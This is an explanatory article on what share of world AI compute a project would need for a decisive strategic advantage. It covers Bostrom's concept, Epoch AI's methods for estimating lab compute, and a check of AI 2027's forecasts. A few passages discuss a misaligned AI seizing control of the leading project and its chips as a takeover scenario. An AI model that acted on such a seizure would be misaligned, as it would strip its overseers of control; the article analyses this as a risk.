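# How Much of the World's Compute a Project Would Need for a Decisive Strategic Advantage

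## What a decisive strategic advantage is and why compute share bears on it

A project has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not it tries to. The term and the quoted wording come from *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machines that far exceed human intelligence, as quoted in Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*. Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could get so far ahead of the others that it would dictate the future. Forecasters have since written scenarios in which this happens, including AI 2027, and they give the leading project a specific share of the world's AI chips. Whether a given share would be enough is harder to determine than the scenarios make it look.

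### Having the advantage and using it

Bostrom distinguished whether a project will attain a decisive strategic advantage from whether it will then use that advantage to form a "singleton", according to *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group. A singleton is a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve every major problem of global coordination. A project could attain the advantage without forming one.

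The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 shows how hard it is to tell whether a country had a decisive strategic advantage that it didn't use. One commenter on KatjaGrace's summary argued that the United States could have dominated the world if it had bombed Soviet cities and kept replenishing its few weapons while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Nobody can settle the argument because the United States never tried.

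The holder of a decisive strategic advantage may be a company, a state or an AI system. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a lead in time can be enough to gain one even when AI improves without sudden jumps. Kokotajlo worries about a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend, inside the leading project. He does not expect a human group to take over the world. He thinks a human project that did control its AI might hold back and use its strength for something like helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. The chip count starts out the same in both cases, because a misaligned AI that seizes control of a project also gets the project's computers.

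It matters that one decision-maker directs the whole. KatjaGrace notes that the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if different owners ran them for their own ends. She adds that new technologies usually turn out this way.

The capability needed for a decisive strategic advantage also changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but would not today. The entry also distinguishes domination, which may require being safe from every present and future attack, from destruction, which requires only the ability to strike. Sotala, by contrast, suggests that if attack is easier than defence, a fairly small edge in one critical skill, such as biological warfare, might be enough, provided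 that the attacker could keep its power plants and factories running afterwards. On that view, a project could gain a decisive advantage with far less than general superiority, and so perhaps with far less compute.

### AI compute and what projects do with it

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips suited to training and running AI models. It is one of three technical inputs to an AI system, along with data and algorithms (the procedures that turn data and computation into a working model). Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that people can easily share data, algorithms and finished models, and that one person's use does not interfere with another's. A chip is a physical object, so its owner can keep others from using it, and a rival who steals a model still needs hardware to run it. This difference explains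 much of the attention to chips.

Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), which measure processing power relative to one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, calculates H100e in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

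In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) measures compute slightly differently, multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each. He counts only chips at least about a quarter as efficient as the H100. The choice of measure rarely matters, since a chip that works with half as many bits usually performs about twice as many operations. Both measures rely on manufacturers' specifications, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ from them.

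A project spends its compute in three ways.

- **Training compute** goes into producing or improving a model. An everyday example is the long run of calculations that turns a mass of text into next year's version of a chatbot.
- **Experiment compute** goes into trying out research ideas, apart from the runs that produce the final models. Suppose a team suspects that more algebra textbooks in the training data would improve a model's arithmetic. It trains two small models, one with the extra books and one without, and compares them before anyone touches the big run.
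- **Inference compute** runs finished models. Someone asks a chatbot to plan a week of dinners, and chips in a data centre work out the reply. The same kind of compute runs AI workers inside the project, for instance a thousand copies of one model fixing bugs overnight.

The split between inference and research varies between companies and over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes both experiments and training. In 2024, a larger share went to research and development, with most of that used for experiments and the rest for final training runs. Two projects with the same number of chips can therefore devote quite different amounts of compute to research, so their shares of the world's compute don't show which does more.

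### Why scenarios speak of shares

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in two years, from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. By the same estimates, Google DeepMind had nearly 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, so OpenAI led by only about 10% despite this growth. The uncertainty ranges overlap so much that DeepMind may have been ahead.

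Everybody is buying chips. To see whether a project has pulled away from a rival one has to divide, and the division removes the world total. Write *W* for the world's AI compute, *s* for the leader's share and *r* for the rival's:

compute ratio = (*s* × *W*) / (*r* × *W*) = *s* / *r*

If all parties grow tenfold, *W* grows tenfold and the compute ratio stays where it was.

Dean's forecast also separates growth in the world's compute from growth in the leader's share. He projected that the leading company's compute would grow fortyfold between March 2025 and December 2027, from around 500,000 H100e to around 20 million. About a factor of ten came from growth in the world's stock, from 10 million to 100 million H100e, and a factor of four from a rise in the leader's share, from 5% to 20%. Only the rise in share improves the leader's position relative to the world as a whole, and even that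 overstates its gain on its closest competitors, since Dean expected the shares of the leading AI companies in general to roughly triple.

A project's share of compute also indicates how much it would have to make up by other means. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's summary, argued that small groups with a technological advantage normally lose it because the rest of the world does more research than they do. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Similar reasoning applies to compute. On the crude assumption that output rises in proportion to the number of chips, a project with 1% of the world's total would have to use each chip 99 times as well as the others do to match their combined output. A project with 20% would have to use each chip only four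 times as well.

Compute is only part of the comparison. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom reasoned that if every developer had the same algorithms, differences in performance would come mainly from unequal access to computation and data. But he also thought a single company or small group was more likely to find a critical algorithmic breakthrough than to gain a similarly large advantage by controlling "the lion's share" of the world's computing power. Compute share is therefore most informative when rivals know roughly the same things. If one of them has made a large secret discovery, its share understates its strength.

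### AI that does AI research

The scenarios depend on a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the work of AI research, the research yields better AI systems, and those do the next round of work faster. A modest difference in chips would matter less if it only led to modestly better chatbots. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), another supplement to AI 2027, puts software at the centre of this loop. A project can use a better algorithm almost at once to train a better AI, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to produce at scale.

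They divide research into choosing experiments, which includes interpreting the results, and carrying them out, which means writing the code and then running and monitoring it. They expect AI to automate the second part first, because examples of code are plentiful and it is easier to check whether code works than whether an idea was worth pursuing. They estimate that an AI that made coding about a hundred times faster would make research as a whole only about five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and then decide what to try next.

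This loop needs chips to run the AI researchers, to run their experiments, and to train the successor model. That is the main reason to expect a project with a larger share of compute to progress faster, though how much faster depends on which of these uses limits the project most.

The research speed multiplier is how many times faster a project's AI research advances with AI help than without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland call it the "AI R&D progress multiplier" and define it as the number of weeks of work without AI that would match one week with it. In AI 2027's first example, one week with AI matches 1.5 weeks without it, so the multiplier is 1.5. The measure covers the whole research process, including waiting time, but excludes gains from buying more chips.

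The calendar time is the time that humans alone would need, divided by the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that humans would take about four years to get from a "superhuman coder", an AI that outdoes a company's best programmer, to an AI that outdoes its best researcher, assuming the superhuman coder doesn't already do so. Four years of human work would take about ten months at a multiplier of 5, and about two months at 25. In their simulation, the multiplier climbs from 5 to 25 along the way, and the work takes a little under four months. The four-year estimate is uncertain, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years.

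Other measures of acceleration can be mistaken for the research speed multiplier. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked forecasters about a future period in which a year's worth of past progress would happen every four months. This is a threefold acceleration, but METR counted progress from larger computers as well as from better algorithms. A field could therefore accelerate threefold with a research speed multiplier well below 3 if it was also buying chips faster than before.

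The multiplier measures how much faster a project's research runs than it would without AI, so a leader whose research runs five times faster gains no ground if its rival's does too. Suppose two projects start level, and for a year the leader has a multiplier of 5 and the rival a multiplier of 3. The leader makes five years' worth of unaided progress and the rival three. At its own pace, the rival would need another eight months to get where the leader is, so the leader's clock-time lead is eight months. This calculation assumes that both would have advanced equally fast without AI, that the rival copies nothing, and that neither runs into diminishing returns. Diminishing returns could erase the lead, because a high multiplier brings a project sooner to the limit of what its chips allow, and a slower rival can catch up while the leader is stuck there.

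### From a share to an advantage

Inferring a claim about world domination from a figure such as "20% of the world's AI compute" requires answering five questions, and the argument fails if any answer is weak.

1. What share does the project have, and is it a share of the chips that companies own or of the chips that they use?
2. Against whom does the share count: the nearest rival, a rival state, or everyone else combined?
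3. How much faster does the extra compute make the project's research?
4. How long does the lead last once rivals copy what they can, or once a government merges their laboratories?
5. What could the project do to its rivals with the lead, given that they have armies and chips of their own?

There is no accepted share of the world's compute above which a project would have a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify a quantity of compute. Dean projected that the largest two or three AI companies would each have 15–20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, but this forecast does not establish how much they would need. He called his estimates of compute production and distribution informed but uncertain. The later parts of his forecast, on how the leader would use its compute, depend far more heavily on AI 2027's story of rapid progress. In December 2025 Kokotajlo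 and Lifland added a disclaimer to their own forecast, saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from conclusively.

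## How to measure a project's share of the world's compute

OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI compute running in the world at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but owned almost none of it. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but much of that served advertisers, search users and cloud customers. Its laboratory, Google DeepMind, may have had no more compute available than OpenAI.

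A project's measured share therefore depends on four choices: whether to count the chips it owns or the chips it uses, which unit to count them in, whether to include chips that a buyer has paid for but not yet switched on, and how many of a parent company's chips to attribute to its AI laboratory. Each choice can change the result by a third or more.

### Step 1: choose owned or used compute

Most of the world's AI chips belong to "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest fleets of data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned around 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, more than any other company. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024. When a laboratory rents chips, Epoch AI counts them as belonging to the cloud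 company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in a ranking of owners.

A rental contract can move a large amount of compute from one project to another without changing who owns it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2. Colossus 1 holds over 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100e. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for the capacity it rents at both sites. SpaceX owned about 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that the deal left only around 1.1 million for SpaceX's own laboratory, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

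Used compute is a better measure of research speed than owned compute, because a chip speeds up the research of whoever runs programs on it. Ownership matters if the owner might take the chips back. Long contracts make that unlikely in normal times (the industry research firm SemiAnalysis describes five years as typical), but in a crisis an owner could break its contracts, or a government could order it to, and projects' shares of used compute could change quickly.

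"Used" here means available. Epoch does not estimate how much of the time the chips sit idle.

Some compute runs a project's models but is not under the project's control. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres. Epoch AI leaves this capacity out of OpenAI's total, and including it might raise that total by up to about 25%. Epoch does count the equivalent capacity at Anthropic's cloud partners, because Anthropic pays for it, and this makes up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. The two companies' figures are therefore not quite comparable. There is good reason to exclude such compute for both companies when measuring strategic advantage, because a laboratory that cannot move these chips from serving customers to research gets only revenue from them.

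### Step 2: choose the unit

At the end of 2025, China owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute measured by processing power, or about 11% measured by the electric power the chips need. Epoch AI uses the first measure, in H100 equivalents (H100e). The compute forecast of Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in a world of advanced AI, uses the second, in gigawatts (GW). Both figures come from Epoch's database of chip owners. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, and Chinese chips use more electricity for the same number of operations. The two percentages imply that Chinese-owned chips draw more than twice as much power per operation as everyone else's.

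Europe 2031 prefers gigawatts because policymakers plan electricity grids in them, and because it mainly compares Europe with the United States, which use the same hardware. For a race in AI research, the H100e figure is more relevant, since the extra electricity an inefficient chip uses doesn't produce extra research. Even 5% may be too high as a measure of useful work, because Huawei's chips may fall further short of their rated performance than Nvidia's do.

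Power figures are also easy to mismatch, because they can cover the chips alone, all the computing equipment, or the whole building with its cooling. A data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW for the end of 2025, most likely for its computing equipment. Dividing that by Europe 2031's world total of about 30 GW of data-centre capacity gives OpenAI a 6% share. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a much smaller total, just over 10 GW, for the chips in an earlier edition of Epoch's sales database, and dividing by that gives almost 19%. Neither share is a sound estimate, because OpenAI's figure probably doesn't cover the same equipment as either total.

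A third possible unit is the capacity to run AI models. Dean treated processing power as "a strong proxy" for this too. But a chip running an AI agent through a long task must also move a lot of data to and from memory and other chips, which an H100e count ignores. In November 2026 Epoch published an Inference Performance Index meant to account for this. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each comes with about 262,000 tokens (word fragments) of earlier text.

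Changing the unit makes a large difference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI workers (inference capacity) grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its processing power grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation supplied 73% of the inference capacity but only 50% of the processing power, according to the ixbt.com article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026, in Russian). A project with 10% of the world's processing power, all of it in Blackwell chips, would therefore have had nearly 15% of the inference capacity. The index of inference capacity is calculated from chip specifications and can be quite inaccurate. When Epoch checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, a Blackwell chip achieved about half the predicted output.

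H100e is the only one of these units with comparable published estimates for the leading laboratories. It works for a first estimate of a project's share, but it may understate the share of projects with the newest chips.

### How 1.9 gigawatts becomes 1.7 million H100e

Laboratories rarely disclose which chips they have, so analysts must infer the number from other information. OpenAI has published its total power, which tripled from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW during 2024 and had reached 1.9 GW when 2025 ended. Epoch AI converts these figures as follows.

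1. **Interpret the power figure.** Epoch puts a 90% chance on its meaning computing equipment and 10% on its meaning the whole facility. After allowances for rounding and error, the median for the end of 2025 is 1,950 megawatts (MW).
2. **Divide the power among chip models.** OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling at the time, after a delay of between half a quarter and two quarters.
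3. **Turn power into chips.** An H100 needs about 1,450 watts once one includes its share of the server and other equipment. A GB200, from the Blackwell generation, needs about 2,090.
4. **Turn chips into H100e.** A megawatt of H100s is about 690 H100e. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s is about 1,210.

By the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly three chips of the H100's generation for every two Blackwells. At that mix, a megawatt powers about 945 H100e, so 1,950 MW would power 1.84 million. Epoch's full model also includes some older, less efficient A100s, and its median estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

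The conversion also explains how OpenAI's compute could grow seventeenfold in two years while its power grew only nine and a half times. The added power ran better chips, which deliver more compute per megawatt.

Epoch checked this power-based estimate against OpenAI's spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, enough to rent 1.64 million H100e at that year's prices. The two estimates agree, which is reassuring because they use different evidence. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power, though their uncertainty ranges overlap.

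### Step 3: count chips sold or chips running

OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e were in operation, but it is less clear which world total to divide them by. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but a chip can spend weeks or months in transit, in storage or in a half-built data centre before it starts running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

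One quarter's delay matters this much because sales are growing quickly. On these figures, a fifth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 was sold in the last three months of that year.

| World total used | H100e | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 20 million | 9% |
| Chips running, one-quarter delay | 16 million | 11% |
| Chips running, two-quarter delay | 12 million | 14.5% |

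The 9% figure is too low because it compares OpenAI's running chips with a total that includes chips others have not yet installed. The other two figures account for Epoch's range of 10–15%. Given the uncertainty about OpenAI's own compute, the share could be from about 8% to 18%.

There is little evidence on the delay. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year that it took only weeks. Such short times support the figure of 16 million. But the delay could be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when a chip reaches the server assembler, before any cloud company has it. Overheating racks also held up many early Blackwell installations for months.

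The total of chips sold is an estimate. It covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and leaves out the chips of some smaller ones, such as Meta. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had added about a million H100e, or 5%, to the total in its ownership data. An error of this size barely affects a share of 11% and is a smaller problem than the installation delay.

### Step 4: decide how much of a parent company counts

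Google and Meta use AI chips for much besides building frontier models. Meta's recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, use their own large AI models. Counting all of Google's AI chips as DeepMind's would make DeepMind by far the largest project in the world.

Epoch AI starts from the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned and takes 69% of them to be running, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's finance chief said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models accounted for 35% of the cloud half, mostly through companies that pay to use Gemini, and for 57% of the internal half:

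DeepMind's part = (0.5 × 35%) + (0.5 × 57%) = 46%

This gives 1.58 million H100e. Epoch acknowledges that the two most important percentages are guesses. DeepMind's share of the fleet could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

For Meta, the same method gives 1.72 million H100e in operation, of which Meta Superintelligence Labs used about half. In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but it then changed its plans and promised the laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". Including a small amount of rented capacity, the laboratory's total is about 1 million H100e.

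Anthropic has no parent company, but the estimate of its compute relies on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published medians for all five laboratories. The last column shows each median divided by the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025.

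| Laboratory | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

On this basis, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used 22% of running compute, or 30% if only 12 million H100e were running. Both figures are within the 20–30% range Epoch gave in May. The labs inside Google and Meta add roughly another 15%.

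If 16 million H100e were running, the five together had 38% of the world's compute. Dividing the same medians by 12 million gives 51%, but this is inconsistent because a longer installation delay would also mean that fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running. Adjusting their laboratories' figures to match lowers the total to about 47%. Epoch's conclusion that the five probably had under half therefore still holds, though only narrowly if the delay was long. The rest of the world's compute went to smaller AI companies, openly available models, and uses such as advertising, biology and robotics.

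### Chips that the counts miss

Epoch's 5% figure for China excludes chips smuggled into the country despite American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates these at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Adding the median to the chips that Chinese companies acquired openly raises China's share from just over 5% to about 9%, while the low and high estimates give roughly 7% and 14%. This assumes that the world total already includes the smuggled chips as sales to other buyers. The correction for smuggling could be as large as the difference between measuring in gigawatts and measuring in H100e. The evidence for smuggling consists of indictments, press investigations and gaps in trade statistics. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while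 Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Other researchers count chips by location. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) put the United States at 75% and China at 15% in March 2025. Its list of individual supercomputers covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the shares could be distorted if some countries are better documented than others. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch's data on AI computing clusters, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because China discloses so little.

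The 71% figure is the share of the world's compute that five American companies own, wherever it is located, and the 72% figure is the share located in the United States, whoever owns it.

Neither method attributes chips rented abroad to the renter. If a Chinese company rents an American firm's chips in Malaysia, a count by owner assigns them to the American firm and a count by location assigns them to Malaysia. Only a count by user would assign them to the Chinese company, and Epoch's data on users don't yet cover any Chinese laboratories. These percentages also combine the chips of many companies, so they don't measure the share held by a single Chinese project. One project would command all of those chips only if the state merged the companies' efforts.

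### How quickly the share could rise

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. Epoch AI offers what it calls a naïve illustration of where this could lead. Suppose that the two largest users, OpenAI and Anthropic, start with a joint share of 20% and keep growing fourfold a year against the world's threefold. Their share then rises by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

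The share doubles to 41% in two and a half years and reaches 84% in five, which Epoch rounds to about 80%. The formula passes 100% after about five and a half years, so the difference in growth rates has to end before then. By the same formula, OpenAI's share would grow from 11% at the end of 2025 to 19% two years later, within the 15–20% that Dean forecast in AI 2027 for the largest companies.

Concentration in two companies also differs from concentration in one. If two equal companies had a combined share of 84%, each would have 42% and face a rival of its own size.

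Several things could stop the rise. The two companies need revenue or investment to outbid everyone else for chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, but Epoch considers that pace almost certainly unsustainable. Google and Meta could also direct more of their own chips to their AI labs. OpenAI's plans already suggest somewhat slower growth. If its forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 means 12 GW by the end of that year, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

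Chip production is the harder limit. Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's compute, they can grow only about as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling their compute, they would need the world's spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even with better chips. Epoch thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. This limit would slow the laboratories' growth without reducing the share they had already gained.

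Data from later in 2026 suggest that the world total is growing more slowly than the illustration assumes. Epoch AI finds that the compute of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Spending on compute by the two leading users has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

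However, the amount of compute that a given sum buys changes over time. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so three times the money could buy nearly four times the compute. But rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and a company that paid the higher price on everything would get only 2.3 times the compute. The world's processing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so OpenAI's share could have risen by half over a year or fallen slightly, depending on the prices in its contracts. Epoch expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple in 2026, which would raise its share, but has made no formal forecast for the end of the year.

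Estimates from the end of 2025 are already well out of date. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, more compute than OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025.

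## The shares that takeover scenarios assume

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives a fictional American company called OpenBrain 20% of the world's AI compute in August 2027. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has 10%, and all American companies together have 70%. OpenBrain stands for whichever company is ahead, and the scenario puts the others three to nine months behind it.

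The 20% comes from Dean's supplement, where he forecasts how many AI chips factories can produce and then which companies will be able to pay for them. It is not an estimate of how much compute a project would need to dominate the world.

### How many chips the world will have

Dean expects the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. He gets the growth rate by multiplying the yearly improvement in chips (1.35-fold) by the yearly growth in the chip area that factories produce (1.65-fold).

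The first rate is a historical trend from Epoch AI, and Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected Rubin, the standard chip of 2027, to perform six times as many operations per second as an H100. It would be about 2.4 times as large, so it would perform 2.5 times as many operations per second for each square millimetre. Growing 1.35-fold a year for three years gives nearly the same increase, about 2.46 times.

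Dean based the second rate on the tightest limits in the supply chain, which were advanced packaging (the step that joins a processor to its memory) and the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need. Etching the silicon was not a limit yet, because AI chips took up at most 3% of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. He expected packaging and memory capacity to double each year, but he divided that doubling by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make than the last. This gives growth of about 1.65-fold a year. He thought silicon would become the limit after 2027 and slow the growth in output to about 1.25-fold a year.

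On these assumptions, factories in 2027 produce chips with the total area of 25 million H100s, and each chip does 2.4 times the work of an H100 per unit of area. This adds 60 million H100e to the 40 million that already exist. Because that one year's production makes up 60% of the forecast total of 100 million, a delay of a few months in the newest chips would lower the total considerably.

### Who gets to use them

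Dean then divided the total among the chips' users. He separated work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the other things that Google, Meta and Chinese companies do with their chips. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

| User | Share at the end of 2024 | Share at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (assumed leader) | 5% | 20% |
| Google's AGI work | 6% | 16% |
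| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| China's AGI work | 2–3% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta's AGI work | 4% | 6% |

These six users' combined share of the world's AI compute grows from about a quarter to about three-quarters in three years. OpenAI's rise is part of a general shift of chips towards AGI projects and away from smaller companies and uses such as advertising. Its 20% share is only 1.25 times the 16% used for Google's AGI work.

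Two different mechanisms drive the rise. OpenAI and Anthropic buy their way up. Dean projected that the leading company's revenue would grow from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, and that Microsoft and Amazon would build data centres to meet the demand. Google instead moves chips it already has. Its share of the chips that companies own actually falls, from 21% to 18%, but the part of its fleet working on AGI goes from 30% to 90%:

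- end of 2024: 21% × 30% = 6%
- end of 2027: 18% × 90% = 16%

Google's management could decide to make this change without outbidding anyone for chips, but the company would have to give up the income those chips earn elsewhere.

Dean put OpenAI in first place as an illustration. He modelled a single leader because he expected a lead in AI to help the leader pull further ahead, by bringing in revenue for more chips and by automating research. In a footnote he calls this relatively uncertain and adds that the projections for the "leading AI company" could describe any of the top one to three companies.

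Dean multiplied 2.25-fold annual growth in the world's compute by 1.5-fold annual growth in the leader's share to get 3.4-fold annual growth in the leader's compute. Over three years, that turns the 460,000 H100e he estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2024 into 18 million. The rates are rounded. A share that starts at 5% and grows by exactly half each year reaches 17% in three years, and it needs to grow nearly 1.6-fold a year to reach 20%. The 20% is therefore the top of Dean's range of 15–20%, and the leader in the story already has that share in August 2027, when Dean's forecast is between 16% and 18%.

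### Where the story and the supplement disagree

China's share matters most for the race, but the story and its supplement give different figures. In the story, China has 10% of the world's compute in August 2027. In the supplement it has about 13%, with nine-tenths of that, or 12% of the world's compute, going to AGI work. The two can nearly be reconciled using a footnote to the story, which puts 60% of China's compute in DeepCent's main data-centre zone and another 15% at DeepCent's disposal elsewhere. Three-quarters of 13% is about 10%, so the 10% makes sense as DeepCent's share but not as the whole country's. OpenBrain has twice the compute of its Chinese rival if the rival has 10%, and 1.7 times as much if it has 12%.

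Dean's figures for xAI are also inconsistent. He writes that the company uses exactly the compute it owns, but gives it 9% of the world's total as an owner and 12% as a user. The 9% figure is probably right. With xAI at 12%, all the user shares add up to about 104%, including the parts of Google's and Meta's fleets that do other work. Using 9% instead lowers the total to about 101%, which rounding could explain.

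The American total is less clear. American companies have 70% of the world's compute in the story, but in the supplement they own 87% and use at least 76%. Part of the gap comes from chips that American companies own but rent out abroad. The 70% is the cautious figure, a little below the 75% that Pilz and colleagues measured for supercomputers located in the United States in 2025. Their measurement isn't a fully independent check on the forecast, since Dean thanks Pilz for helping with it.

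A footnote set in September 2027 gives OpenBrain's project 100 million H100e, which must be a mistake. In Dean's forecast, the whole world reaches that number only in December, and the leading company averages 12 million in the third quarter. The footnote's estimate that OpenBrain could train Agent-4, the AI central to the rest of the plot, in about three weeks on a large part of the cluster is based on the larger number. With 12 million H100e, the same run would take about 25 weeks. The mistake doesn't affect the shares, but it makes the story's timetable for that autumn look more achievable than it would be under the story's own chip forecast.

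### The forecast against the end of 2025

The forecast covers a date that has now passed, so one can compare it with Epoch AI's later estimates.

| Quantity | Forecast for late 2025 | Estimate for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World compute | 18 million H100e | about 20 million H100e sold |
| Leader's share | 9% | 9% of chips sold, 10–15% of chips running |
| Leader's compute (supplement) | 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million H100e |
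| Leader's compute (story) | 2.5 million H100e | 1.74 million H100e |
| Leader's spending on compute in 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| China's share | about 12% | about 5% in H100e, 11% in gigawatts |

Dean's 9% for the leader was right because his world total counts chips from when they ship, whereas Epoch AI's 10–15% is a share of the chips in operation.

Dean's total for the world is also close, partly because he overestimated the starting stock and underestimated its growth. Epoch estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so if it ended the year at 20 million H100e, it must have begun at less than 7 million. Dean estimated 8.5 million for that date and expected the stock to little more than double. He also overestimated OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 by about a fifth, so his ratio of OpenAI's compute to the world's was nearly right for that date.

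Growth since then has been somewhat faster than Dean assumed. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*, the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though the rate had fallen to 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. From 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, capacity would reach 101 million after two years at Dean's rate of 2.25-fold a year, or 135 million at 2.6-fold.

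The story's figure of 2.5 million H100e for OpenBrain, by contrast, was too high, falling above Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI. Yet the story's figure for OpenBrain's power, 2 GW, almost exactly matches what OpenAI reported. The story assumed that OpenBrain's chips would do more work per watt than OpenAI's did.

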